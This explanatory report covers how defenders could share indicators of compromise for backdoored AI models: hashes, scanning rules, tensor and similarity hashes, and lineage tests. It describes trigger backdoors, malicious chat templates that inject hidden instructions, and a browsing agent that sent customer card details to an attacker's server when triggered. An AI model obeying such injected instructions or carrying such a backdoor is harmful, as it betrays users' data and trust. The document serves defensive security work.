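# Indicators of Compromise for Backdoored AI Models: What One Organization Can Share to Warn Others

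## What are an indicator of compromise and a backdoored model?

An indicator of compromise is evidence that others can use to check whether they have, or have encountered, the same malicious thing. The simplest example is a file hash, a short string of characters that a standard algorithm computes from a file's contents. When a security team finds a malicious program, it can publish the program's hash. Any other organization can then hash its own files and look for a match within minutes, without needing to understand how the malware works.

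A backdoored model is an AI model that behaves normally until a condition chosen by an attacker appears in its input. It contains much less for an indicator to match. The file may contain no malicious code. It holds millions or billions of numbers set by training, called weights, and their only fault is that together they produce one extra behavior in one rare circumstance. Whoever finds such a model can hash the file, but the hash changes as soon as somebody compresses the model or trains it a little further, and the extra behavior may well remain.

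### Conventional indicators

*Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), published by the internet's technical standards body, defines indicators as "observable artefacts relating to an attacker or their activities". Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin's *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a Lockheed Martin paper that draws on intrusions from 2004 to 2010, sorts them into three types by how analysts obtain them. Atomic indicators, such as network addresses, lose their meaning if broken into smaller parts. Analysts derive computed indicators, such as hashes and regular expressions (patterns that match many similar strings), from incident data. Behavioral indicators combine the other types to describe what an intruder does, for instance using a program that sends a certain pattern of traffic to a certain address at a certain rate, then replacing it with one that has a known hash. Defenders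 also write scanning rules, often in a format called YARA, that look for telltale strings or bytes inside a file and so can catch a family of similar files, while a hash catches only one.

In TaoSecurity's *The Origin of the Term Indicators of Compromise (IOCs)* (2018), Richard Bejtlich finds the phrase "indicators of compromise" in a 2003 textbook on incident response by Kevin Mandia and co-authors. He dates the modern, formal concept to January 2010, when Mandia's company, Mandiant, described it in a report and published a machine-readable format. Accounts differ somewhat on the dates and the credit. *When Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) Entered the Mainstream Enterprise* (2015) says Mandiant popularized the term from about 2007, and readers who commented on Bejtlich's post credited the format to David Ross, who wrote its specification.

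For AI models, the form of those early indicators matters more than who invented them. Mandiant's 2010 example was a logical expression that joined many pieces of evidence, and in the post introducing it, Mandiant criticized the habit of exchanging tables of "known bad" names and hashes. Gibb and Kerr (2013), in *OpenIOC*, were still reminding Mandiant's readers that indicators are not signatures. The older form may suit a model with no single telltale mark better than the list of hashes that many people now picture.

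Indicators also differ in how long they stay useful. *The Pyramid of Pain* (David Bianco, 2013), the standard account, ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers have to go to once defenders block them. Bianco wrote it in some frustration at how defenders were using a new Mandiant report on one hacking group. They were busy with the appendix that listed domain names and paid little attention to the one on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved.

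| Level, from the bottom up | Example | What the attacker must do to recover |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The hash of a malicious attachment | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | A server that malware contacts | Move to another address |
| Domain names | A site that malware contacts | Register and host a new name, then wait up to a day or two |
| Network and host artifacts | An odd identification string in web requests | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it |
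| Tools | Scanning rules that catch variants of a program | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The way a group reuses stolen credentials | Learn new ways of working, or give up |

Paine and colleagues explain that indicators become less precise as they become more durable. False positives are "effectively nil" for a hash made with a sound algorithm, whereas an indicator near the top of the ranking may also match harmless software. Defenders therefore often combine two imprecise indicators to get one they can trust. A fragile indicator is still useful, because an attacker may not bother to change the file. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes how MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, has since built on Bianco's ranking with a method for designing detections that are hard to evade.

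### A backdoor in a reader of traffic signs

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor of this learned type. One of the paper's experiments used a system that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers tampered with the system's training data so that it would mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a yellow square on it about the size of a Post-it note.

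The yellow square is the trigger, the input condition that activates the hidden behavior. The payload is the behavior that follows, here the misreading. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, was 90.3%. On ordinary photographs, the backdoored system averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without a backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on normal pictures would have accepted it. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the system labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

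The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Someone comparing the two systems might have wondered about that, but a buyer has only the backdoored one.

Gu and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions. Let F be the backdoored model, F* the model that an honest trainer would have delivered, and P(x) a function that equals 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants F to reach the buyer's accuracy threshold on the buyer's own test data, and wants F(x) to differ from F*(x) whenever P(x) = 1. The buyer is in a poor position to detect this because they have only F. They can't compare its outputs with those of F*, and without P they don't know which inputs to test.

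In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, and the payload can be anything the model can write, from a fixed insult to insecure code. In a February 2026 security post, Microsoft describes such a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction and cites the Sleeper Agents experiments at the AI company Anthropic, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. NIST notes that an attacker also needs the trigger to be rare in normal use, or users would find it by accident and grow suspicious.

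### Code, template or weights

A hidden behavior can be in any of three parts of what people download as "a model", and the usual indicators work much better for some of these parts than for others.

Some model files can carry program code, so an attacker can plant malware that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Microsoft treats malware scanning and ordinary software security as the first line of defense against it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reprints hashes and network addresses from real cases on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

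A less obvious place for a backdoor is the chat template, a script stored with the model that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. It runs every time somebody uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered template can add a hidden instruction when a trigger phrase appears. Across eighteen models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger present and showed no measurable loss without it. The weights were exactly those of the original developer, so examining them could not have revealed the backdoor. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

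Yet the template may be the easiest place to search for a hidden conditional behavior. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, a company post on the same research, points out that anyone who reads a template can spot the added logic. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a common format that packs weights and template together, but found only 3,130 distinct templates among them. With so few, a reference list of known good and bad templates looks feasible.

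Warning others about a backdoored model is difficult mostly because its weights offer nothing comparable to read. Gu and colleagues did find groups of artificial neurons in the traffic-sign system that became active only when the sticker was in the picture, but they already knew the trigger and found the neurons by comparing the network's activity on pictures with and without it. Krawczyk and colleagues argue that AI needs new kinds of indicator for such cases. They suggest suspicious weights, unusual patterns in datasets and modified training scripts, but leave the design and testing of these indicators to future work.

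### How models change in circulation

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most organizations start with a base model that someone else has trained. A fine-tune is a base model trained further on new data, usually for a particular task or field. An adapter is a small set of added weights, often of a type called LoRA, that modifies a base model. People can distribute an adapter on its own, so a file far smaller than the model it affects can contain a backdoor. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model, for instance by averaging them. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine.

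Each of these operations yields a file with a new hash, which makes the analogy with malware less exact. Bianco's pyramid measures how much trouble an attacker must take to escape an indicator, but innocent people could change a backdoored model's hash many times with no effort from the attacker. Fogel and colleagues observe that developers typically release weights at full precision and that volunteers then produce the quantized files that most users run.

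The behavior is more durable than the hash, though it can be destroyed. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model that classified American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. In a model retrained from one without the backdoor, the same trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

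### Five tests for a candidate

Anything one organization might send another about a backdoored model has to do roughly what a hash does for malware. Five questions help judge how close it comes.

1. **Does it single out the bad model?** A hash does, for one exact file. Broader evidence will also catch innocent models, and the numbers are unforgiving: Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a check that wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones would raise some 1,800 false alarms. A warning against every descendant of a certain base model could be worse still, since some of those descendants may no longer show the behavior.

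2. **Does it survive changes to the model?** Fine-tuning, merging and quantization by people who mean no harm are one kind of change. Deliberate alteration by an attacker who has read the warning is another, and much the harder to withstand. Evidence that a candidate survives routine quantization says little about how it would fare against an opponent.

3. **Can the receiver check it cheaply?** Much of the appeal of ordinary indicators, in the view of Paine and colleagues, is that a small manufacturer with only basic security can use them. Hashing a file takes an ordinary computer and no expertise. Some checks on models require running a large model many times over on costly hardware. Others need the weights themselves, which rules out customers who reach the model only through a company's online service.

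4. **Can the receiver verify the claim independently?** Matching and verifying are easy to confuse. A matching hash proves that the receiver has the same file as the sender, and nothing about whether the file is bad. With malware the receiver can settle the matter by taking the program apart or running it on an isolated machine. A backdoored model will pass that kind of trial run, because it behaves normally on nearly everything. A receiver without the trigger may have to take the sender's word, which leaves room for honest mistakes and for false accusations against a competitor's model.

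5. **Is it safe to publish?** A hash is of little use to anyone who wants to do harm. A trigger, by contrast, works like a key to every copy of the model still in service. Security teams already limit the spread of sensitive indicators with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that run from free distribution to no sharing beyond the original exchange. Restriction has its own cost. Paine and colleagues report from experience that senders censor themselves more as a sharing group grows, often by stripping out the context, and an indicator without context is not much use to the people who receive it.

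## What do warnings about malicious model files contain?

When the malicious part of a model is a program, a warning about it looks much like a warning about any other malware. Early in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face and ended its report with a list of indicators: four hashes of model files, one network address and the names of the two repositories (a repository is a set of files published under one name). A security team could search for all of these with its existing tools.

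### Programs that run when a model loads

Both models were pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk, and many developers use it for models because it is convenient. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. An instruction can call a function that starts another program. In the files ReversingLabs analyzed, the harmful instructions came first and opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. The rest of each file was broken, so loading it ended in an error, but only after the attacker's code had run.

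Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, also mishandled the broken ending because it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs reproduced the problem with its own harmless file. The scanner reported an error but no danger, even though loading the file still wrote text to the disk. Hugging Face removed the two models within a day of the report and changed the scanner.

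*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) is a fuller warning about a pickle file disguised as a Qwen2 language model. The file had been downloaded 108 times in three days, while Hugging Face's scanners either found no issue or had not yet scanned it. The advisory's table of indicators has 13 entries, including the uploader's account name and the address and port of the attacker's server. Its instructions for anyone who loaded the file are to treat the machine as compromised, look for connections to that server and replace every credential stored on the machine.

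Oddly, the table contains no hash. One hash might not have caught every version of the file, since the uploader made 12 commits (saved changes) in two days, apparently while still adjusting the payload. The file's size was a better clue, because the file was 10.2 KB and the accompanying settings described a 24-layer model that should need about 300 MB. A receiver can make that comparison without knowing anything about this attacker.

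Similar code can also link malicious repositories that have different names. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) warned of a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and used its loading script to fetch a program that steals stored data. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a number that someone probably inflated to make the repository look trustworthy. Investigators then found six more repositories with a similar loading script but quite different names.

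### Instructions hidden in a template

A chat template is also a script, but it only produces text. In 2024, researchers reported that a flaw in one popular program for running models let templates run arbitrary code. Isolating the template engine can fix this kind of flaw. Fogel and colleagues point out that their attack still works on a patched system because it uses only the ordinary conditions and text operations that every template needs.

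Let T be the original template, T′ the altered one and m a conversation. If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, T′(m) is the attacker's instruction followed by T(m). Otherwise T′(m) = T(m), so the model receives the same text it would have received from the original file. No amount of testing without the phrase can therefore reveal the backdoor. But the template contains both the trigger and the instruction in plain text, so anyone who finds them can quote them in a warning.

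Pillar Security and Fujitsu put 500 factual questions to each of the eighteen models, using the clean or the altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. Accuracy collapsed only when the altered template was combined with the trigger. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, one of the largest models, then answered 0.2% of the questions correctly. In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. Models complied in about 90% of cases when the link was to be visible, 81% when it was to be hidden in a comment and 67% when it was to be encoded. Pillar Security had earlier given a single figure of over 90%, which the paper's current results support at best for visible links.

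The researchers also ran three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its replies. Success rates differed from those on the first engine by less than 5% on average. Testing all eighteen models would have given broader evidence, but the similar results have a convincing explanation, which is that each engine runs the template before doing its own processing. A warning about a template should therefore apply whichever engine the receiver uses.

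Backdoors can do more harm in agents, which act through tools as well as writing text. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task on a mock store. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing to the server in three trials without the trigger.

All of this was done in the laboratory. In February 2026, Pillar Security still called the number of tampered templates in circulation an open question.

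### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

Malspark, a security research project, provided a partial answer in November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a November 26 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. "Victims" is too strong a word, as Düzgün's text makes fairly clear, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many machines the malware reached.

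The account Mir2k published two models advertised as "uncensored", each with a Windows trojan named ollie at the end of the file. A GGUF file's header gives the position of every block of weights. Programs that run models read only those positions, so the trojan, which came after the last block, did not affect how the model loaded or answered. The trojan also could not start by itself. The chat template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if a user copied and ran it. ThreatRoundup lists the trojan's capabilities, which include stealing browser passwords, recording keystrokes and mining cryptocurrency.

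The account timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The phrase is surprisingly common for a backdoor trigger, and almost any user would have set it off within a few questions.

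The resulting warning combines many kinds of evidence:

| Indicator | What malspark published | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of model files | SHA-256 values for malicious GGUF files | The machine holds the same file, whatever its name |
| Hash of the trojan | A SHA-256 value for the unpacked program | The trojan has left the model file |
| File traces | `d.exe` in the user's temporary folder and a folder named `ollie` (Mir2k); `payload.ps1` in the Windows temporary folder (timdedid) | Someone, or an agent, ran the command |
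| Network address | The location of the script meant for agents | An agent tried to follow the instruction |
| Scanning rules | Four YARA rules | A file shares telltale content with the attack, even if its hash is new |
| Techniques | Entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' methods | Other traces of the same methods are worth looking for |

The hashes soon proved useful. On November 29, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that Ollama, another distributor of models, still offered one of the files under a different name. Without downloading the model, the reporters compared the hash in Ollama's listing with the one malspark had published, and the two matched. File hashes work best in cases like this, where an unaltered copy appears on another site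 and a third party can identify it without expertise or risk.

Mir2k's models were a harder case because they changed after publication. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they were uploaded on November 22 and 24. The files already contained the trojan, but the templates were clean. The account replaced both templates on November 26 and again about nine hours later.

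A reviewer who read the template on the first day would have approved it, because the template was harmless at that point. Anyone who downloaded the model before the 26th has the trojan without the command that starts it. Each new template also changed the file's hash, so a warning that gave only the final version's hash would miss every earlier copy. The warning needs a hash for each version or a rule that detects the trojan itself. Similarity hashes, which can match files despite small differences, might also help. Receivers have to check each new version of a model they have already approved.

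Malspark also released gguf-radar, a tool that inspects templates and stray bytes without running anything. It can rebuild a malicious file as a clean one without changing the weights, because the attack doesn't depend on them. A hash of the weights alone would match both files. If the attacker had started from somebody else's model, the hash would also match clean copies of that model, so the indicator has to describe the part that the attacker added.

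### Watching what a model does

Scanners that read files depend on knowing what to look for. Ali and Case (2026) argue in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* for loading the model and watching its behavior instead. Their system, ModelShield, runs each model in a separate process, gives it made-up input of a suitable kind, and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or connecting to a server.

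Loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of such calls. ModelShield therefore attaches a tag whenever the model's software begins to load or run the model, and passes the tag to any processes that this starts. It then compares the tagged calls with 195 patterns. In one pattern, a model opens a file of credentials, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. Opening the file isn't enough for a match, because ordinary software opens sensitive files too. These patterns are behavioral indicators in the old Lockheed Martin sense, and repackaging the same payload does not evade them. ModelShield caught all 29 published disguises that Ali and Case tried, and no scanner that only reads files caught them all.

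Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They class two of these, including the false Qwen2 model, as real-world malware. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41, but this comparison favors ModelShield because it excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed.

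In a more informative check on 10,000 of the models, the existing scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. ModelShield found five of those eight. On a separate labeled set, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files and missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. Most of the missed files had payloads that ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message. Ali and Case reasonably don't count these as classification errors, but a company that wants to know whether strangers have put code in its models would probably still want them flagged. Ali and Case recommend using both methods. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is slower than the scanners but fast enough to screen a large site.

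Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until August 19 and found another 105 malicious models, so malspark's five were only some of those on the site.

ModelShield detects only what happens during its own run. A payload that waits for a particular input may not activate, and one written for Windows won't work on ModelShield's Linux machines. The templates in the malspark case would probably have passed too, because they changed only the text that went into the model, and the harm came later, when a user or an agent acted on the reply.

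### Names as identifiers

Nearly all of these warnings list repository names, which are easy to search for in code and download records but are the weakest evidence in the list. The contents of Mir2k's repositories changed while the names stayed the same, and a copy with the same contents appeared on Ollama under a new name. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case from November 2026, in which an account that had published a malicious model came back five hours later under a new name with another.

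Someone else can also take over a model's name. On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of the author's name and the model's own name, and many programs fetch models by that full name alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that after an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name and publish a different model under the same full name.

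When a model disappears along with its author's account, downloads fail until a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, and those failures can warn users. There may be no warning if the author first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the stranger's model.

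Saraf and Balassiano tested two commercial services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing a reverse shell, and gained access to the environment that ran the model on each service. Google now checks daily for models without an author.

A warning that names a model therefore also needs the identifier of the particular version, and preferably a hash. KIberblick likewise advises people who download models to record both and to distribute exactly that file within their organization. A developer's digital signature could tie the name to the contents more firmly.

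### Where readable evidence ends

These indicators describe code, human-readable text, or the traces that code leaves on a machine. A backdoor in the weights contains neither code nor text, which also makes it different from malware stored there. EvilModel, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites, hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, but that malware was still a program. It had to be extracted before it could run, and the extracted file had a hash like any other.

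The backdoored traffic-sign system contained no program to extract. If a language model had that kind of backdoor, gguf-radar could remove a malicious template and any bytes after the last block of weights, then label the file clean, but the file would still contain the backdoor.

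## Can a backdoored model be recognized after it is copied and changed?

An exact copy is easy to recognize, and exact copies are common. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) hashed 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face and found that 1.18 million duplicated another file. About a third of repositories contained at least one such file. If people copy backdoored models as often as ordinary ones, defenders can use a published file hash to find many of the copies.

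Searching for a backdoored model's file hash will find exact copies and almost nothing else. Fine-tuning, merging and quantization all give the file a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Saving the model again can also change the hash, because it may split the same weights across different files or alter the header that lists them.

### Hashing each tensor

A model file stores its weights in arrays of numbers called tensors, usually several to a layer. The common formats begin with a header that gives each tensor's name, shape and position, so software can hash the tensors one at a time. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TensorDex* for 2,890 models from Hugging Face and found that only 741,689 of the 961,509 tensors were unique. They wanted to save disk space, but removing the repeats saved only about 11% of the bytes. In an older sample of 900 models, *Everything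 You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024) found that duplicate layers took up only 5.72% of storage.

Tensor hashes still match after a model's file is re-saved, because the numbers inside are the same. If somebody retrains only a few layers, the hashes of the other layers match too. Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers of their American traffic-sign system on Swedish signs, so hashes of the earlier layers would still have identified it. The hashes would also take up little space in a warning. Lan and colleagues used 16 bytes per tensor, or about 12 MB for their whole collection, but they chose a hash built for speed, and an advisory would need one that resists forgery.

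A warning should include hashes only for tensors that differ from the public base model. An attacker may leave many of the base model's tensors unchanged, and their hashes would also match any harmless model built from the same base that kept them. A full fine-tune or quantization changes the remaining tensors too, so none of the listed hashes would match. Hashes of an adapter's tensors work while people share it as a separate file, but they stop matching once someone merges it into the base model, because the combined weights have new hashes.

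### Hashing for similarity

Malware analysts have long used hashes that give similar results for similar files. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest using such hashes for models, including fuzzy hashing and two related algorithms, TLSH and LZJD. They also suggest deep hashing, in which a neural network learns to turn a model's features into a short binary code, so that similar models get similar codes. They report no experiments on models, and there seems to be no published test of TLSH or fuzzy hashing on model weights.

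Fuzzy hashes may work poorly on fine-tuned models. *SIREN* (2025) describes ssdeep, a fuzzy hash that cuts a file into chunks at points that depend on the content, hashes each chunk and joins the results. Software then compares two of these strings by counting the edits that would turn one into the other. That works if a change leaves long stretches of the file intact, as when a malware author adds one function, but fine-tuning tends to make tiny changes all over the file. Wang and colleagues found that the bits that differ between a fine-tuned model and its base are mostly the least significant ones, and that a weight's sign almost never flips. The weights are therefore nearly the same, but one changed bit is enough to give a chunk a new hash. TLSH, which summarizes how often short byte patterns occur, might instead make unrelated models look alike.

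Methods that compare weights position by position are more promising. Wang and colleagues define the bit distance between two models with n weights each as

D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ),

where H counts the bits that differ between two corresponding weights. When they compared 311 language models, the models clustered by family. A cutoff of 4 bits per weight sorted pairs into "same family" and "different family" with 93.5% accuracy, so roughly one judgment in fifteen was wrong. The cutoff had to be that low because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two releases from Meta, differ by only about 4 bits per weight.

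Computing a bit distance requires both models in full, which is impractical for a warning. Lan and colleagues instead compress each tensor into an 8 KB sketch. A hash function assigns each bit that equals 1 to one of 1,024 counters, which then goes up or down by one. A second set of counters does the same with a different hash function. The differences between two sketches' counters give an estimate of the share of bits that differ between the tensors, which is near 0 for close relatives and about 0.5 for unrelated tensors. The researchers used these sketches to choose which tensors to store as differences from others, and cut storage by 70.5%. This is good evidence that the sketches find close relatives among real language models, although the researchers were not using them to look for a known bad model.

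Other purpose-built hashes have a longer history with image networks. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, describes several that developers could use to spot pirated copies. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) tests another on networks changed by fine-tuning, pruning (setting small weights to zero) and distillation. Some of the networks it tests, such as LeNet, are tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to language models.

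### Testing descent from the weights

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model they started from, but Lan and colleagues found in March 2026 that 74.2% of its 2.75 million repositories had no usable base-model entry. Signed records of descent would help if developers made them. Without such records, a receiver needs a lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another.

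Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built theirs on a simple fact about neural networks. A layer has thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary, because training would have gone just as well if someone had shuffled them at the start. In two models trained separately from random weights, unit 17 of one therefore has no special reason to resemble unit 17 of the other. In a model and its fine-tune it does, because fine-tuning leaves the units where they were. The test proceeds as follows:

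1. Take the same layer from both models and extract the matrix of weights leading into its hidden units. Each row belongs to one unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total similarity.
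4. Use a rank correlation to measure how closely this pairing follows the original order, and convert the result to a p-value, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models.
5. Repeat for every layer and combine the p-values.

The p-values are exact if at least one of the two models had ordinary training. Anyone who treats p-values below 1% as evidence that two models are related will wrongly link 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever data the models were trained on.

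Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One model, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The p-values for Llama 2 and four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not identify them as related.

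Somebody who deliberately shuffles the units can defeat this version. A second version matches the units before comparing them, and it still recognized a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch. It also works across different architectures, though its p-values are no longer exact. Neither version can distinguish a model's parent from another model derived from the same parent.

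A newer tool, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), can do this sort of check in about two minutes on a laptop. It samples 100 to 300 MB of a model that would take 15 GB to download, and compares the sample with stored fingerprints of 37 base models. In a test on real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 fine-tunes and other descendants, and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir stress that this benchmark is small, and they left out two cases that they expected the tool to struggle with. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool found no match for it.

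### Testing descent from the outputs

Customers who reach a model only through an online service have no weights to compare. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only the suspect's answers. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model g and the possible parent f, and record the first token each produces. With T prompts x₁, …, x_T, their similarity is the share of prompts on which the two agree:

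μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)].

A raw score of, say, 40% means little, because unrelated models also agree quite often. The researchers therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect is related to f only if μ is significantly higher than every control's score, after correcting for the number of tests.

On two benchmarks that together include over 600 models, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% (the share of reported relationships that were real) and a recall of 80% to 90% (the share of real relationships it found) with 3,000 prompts per model. More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect similarities unrelated to descent. Precision also depended heavily on the controls, and fell below 10% with only four picked at random from the more varied benchmark.

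Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, retested this method on larger models and found another weakness. The method ranked related pairs above unrelated ones almost 99% of the time when both models received plain text, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the parent received plain text and many of the suspects received their usual chat format. Online services usually add their own formatting, so this mismatch is likely to be common in practice.

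One test of whether a suspect model is related to a source model uses 40 multiple-choice questions. The source model consistently gets these questions wrong, giving a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely choose. The suspect sees each question with its options in several orders, and its score is the share of replies that repeat the source's mistake. A high score suggests that the models are related. Across 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8% of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Checking a suspect took 38 seconds. This is good enough for a company checking a dozen models, but the false-alarm rate is too high for scanning all of Hugging Face.

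A set of questions and wrong answers would be easy and harmless to share. But Zhang and colleagues assume that whoever runs the suspect model doesn't know the questions. If a public advisory printed them, an attacker could train the model to answer differently. The sender could instead give each trusted receiver a different set, which takes about four and a half minutes of computing to make. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives tests with exact p-values for this setting, but they require the source model's training data, which an attacker is unlikely to supply.

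### Why kinship does not show infection

Every method described so far can show that two models are related. But a backdoored fine-tune and a clean one can share the same base, and simple geometry shows that a similarity score can miss the difference between them entirely.

Treat all the weights of a base model as one long vector w, scaled to length 1. Let a clean fine-tune be w + a and a backdoored one w + b. Suppose that a and b each have length 0.01, a change of 1%, and that they point in directions unrelated to w and to each other. Then

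cos(w, w + a) = cos(w, w + b) = 1/√(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995.

Both fine-tunes get the same score, and their similarity to each other is about 0.9999, so no threshold can separate them. An advisory against trusting any model with a similarity above 0.999 to the backdoored one would also cover the base model and all its lightly trained descendants.

Real models are much like this. Bin Adil and Aamir report that fine-tunes of the same base have a similarity of 0.99 or higher, and describe the changes from separate training runs as nearly orthogonal, meaning unrelated in direction. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, had a similarity of 0.9998 to its base, which implies a change of about 2%. Their tool misclassified it as just a conversion of the base to another number format.

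Subtracting the base makes the comparison far more useful. The changes a and b have a similarity of 0. If someone trains the backdoored model further and adds another unrelated change c of length 0.01, the result differs from the base by b + c, which has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to b. A sender who published a sample of b would therefore let others identify descendants of the backdoored model without flagging other models built from the same base. A small sample should not be enough to rebuild the backdoor.

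Bin Adil and Aamir use the same subtraction to work out what went into a merged model. The creator of Monarch-7B had published its recipe, a mixture of three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. From their samples alone, the researchers estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. They then analyzed AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B, with Monarch-7B and two decoys as candidate ancestors. The software assigned all the weight to Monarch-7B.

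The receiver must subtract the right base, or the result is meaningless. If the attacker started from a popular fine-tune, b includes that fine-tune's harmless changes and will also match its other descendants. Overlap on this scale does occur, since the changes in two of Monarch's three parents had a correlation of 0.987. The sender can avoid this problem by subtracting the closest clean ancestor.

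Quantization also complicates recognition because it adds noise. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, which implies rounding errors of about 6% of the weights' length. A backdoored fine-tune's 1% change would be much smaller than these errors, and the similarity to b would fall from 1 to about 0.16. With hundreds of thousands of sampled weights, a similarity of 0.16 should still be distinguishable from chance, but an experiment is needed to confirm this calculation.

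Even a perfect match would show only that one model descends from another. It would not show whether b contains a recognizable trace of the backdoor or whether a particular descendant still has the backdoor.

### Which descendants keep the backdoor?

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiment, the trigger still lowered the retrained model's accuracy on Swedish signs by 13 points. However, only the final layers were retrained, which probably helped preserve the backdoor.

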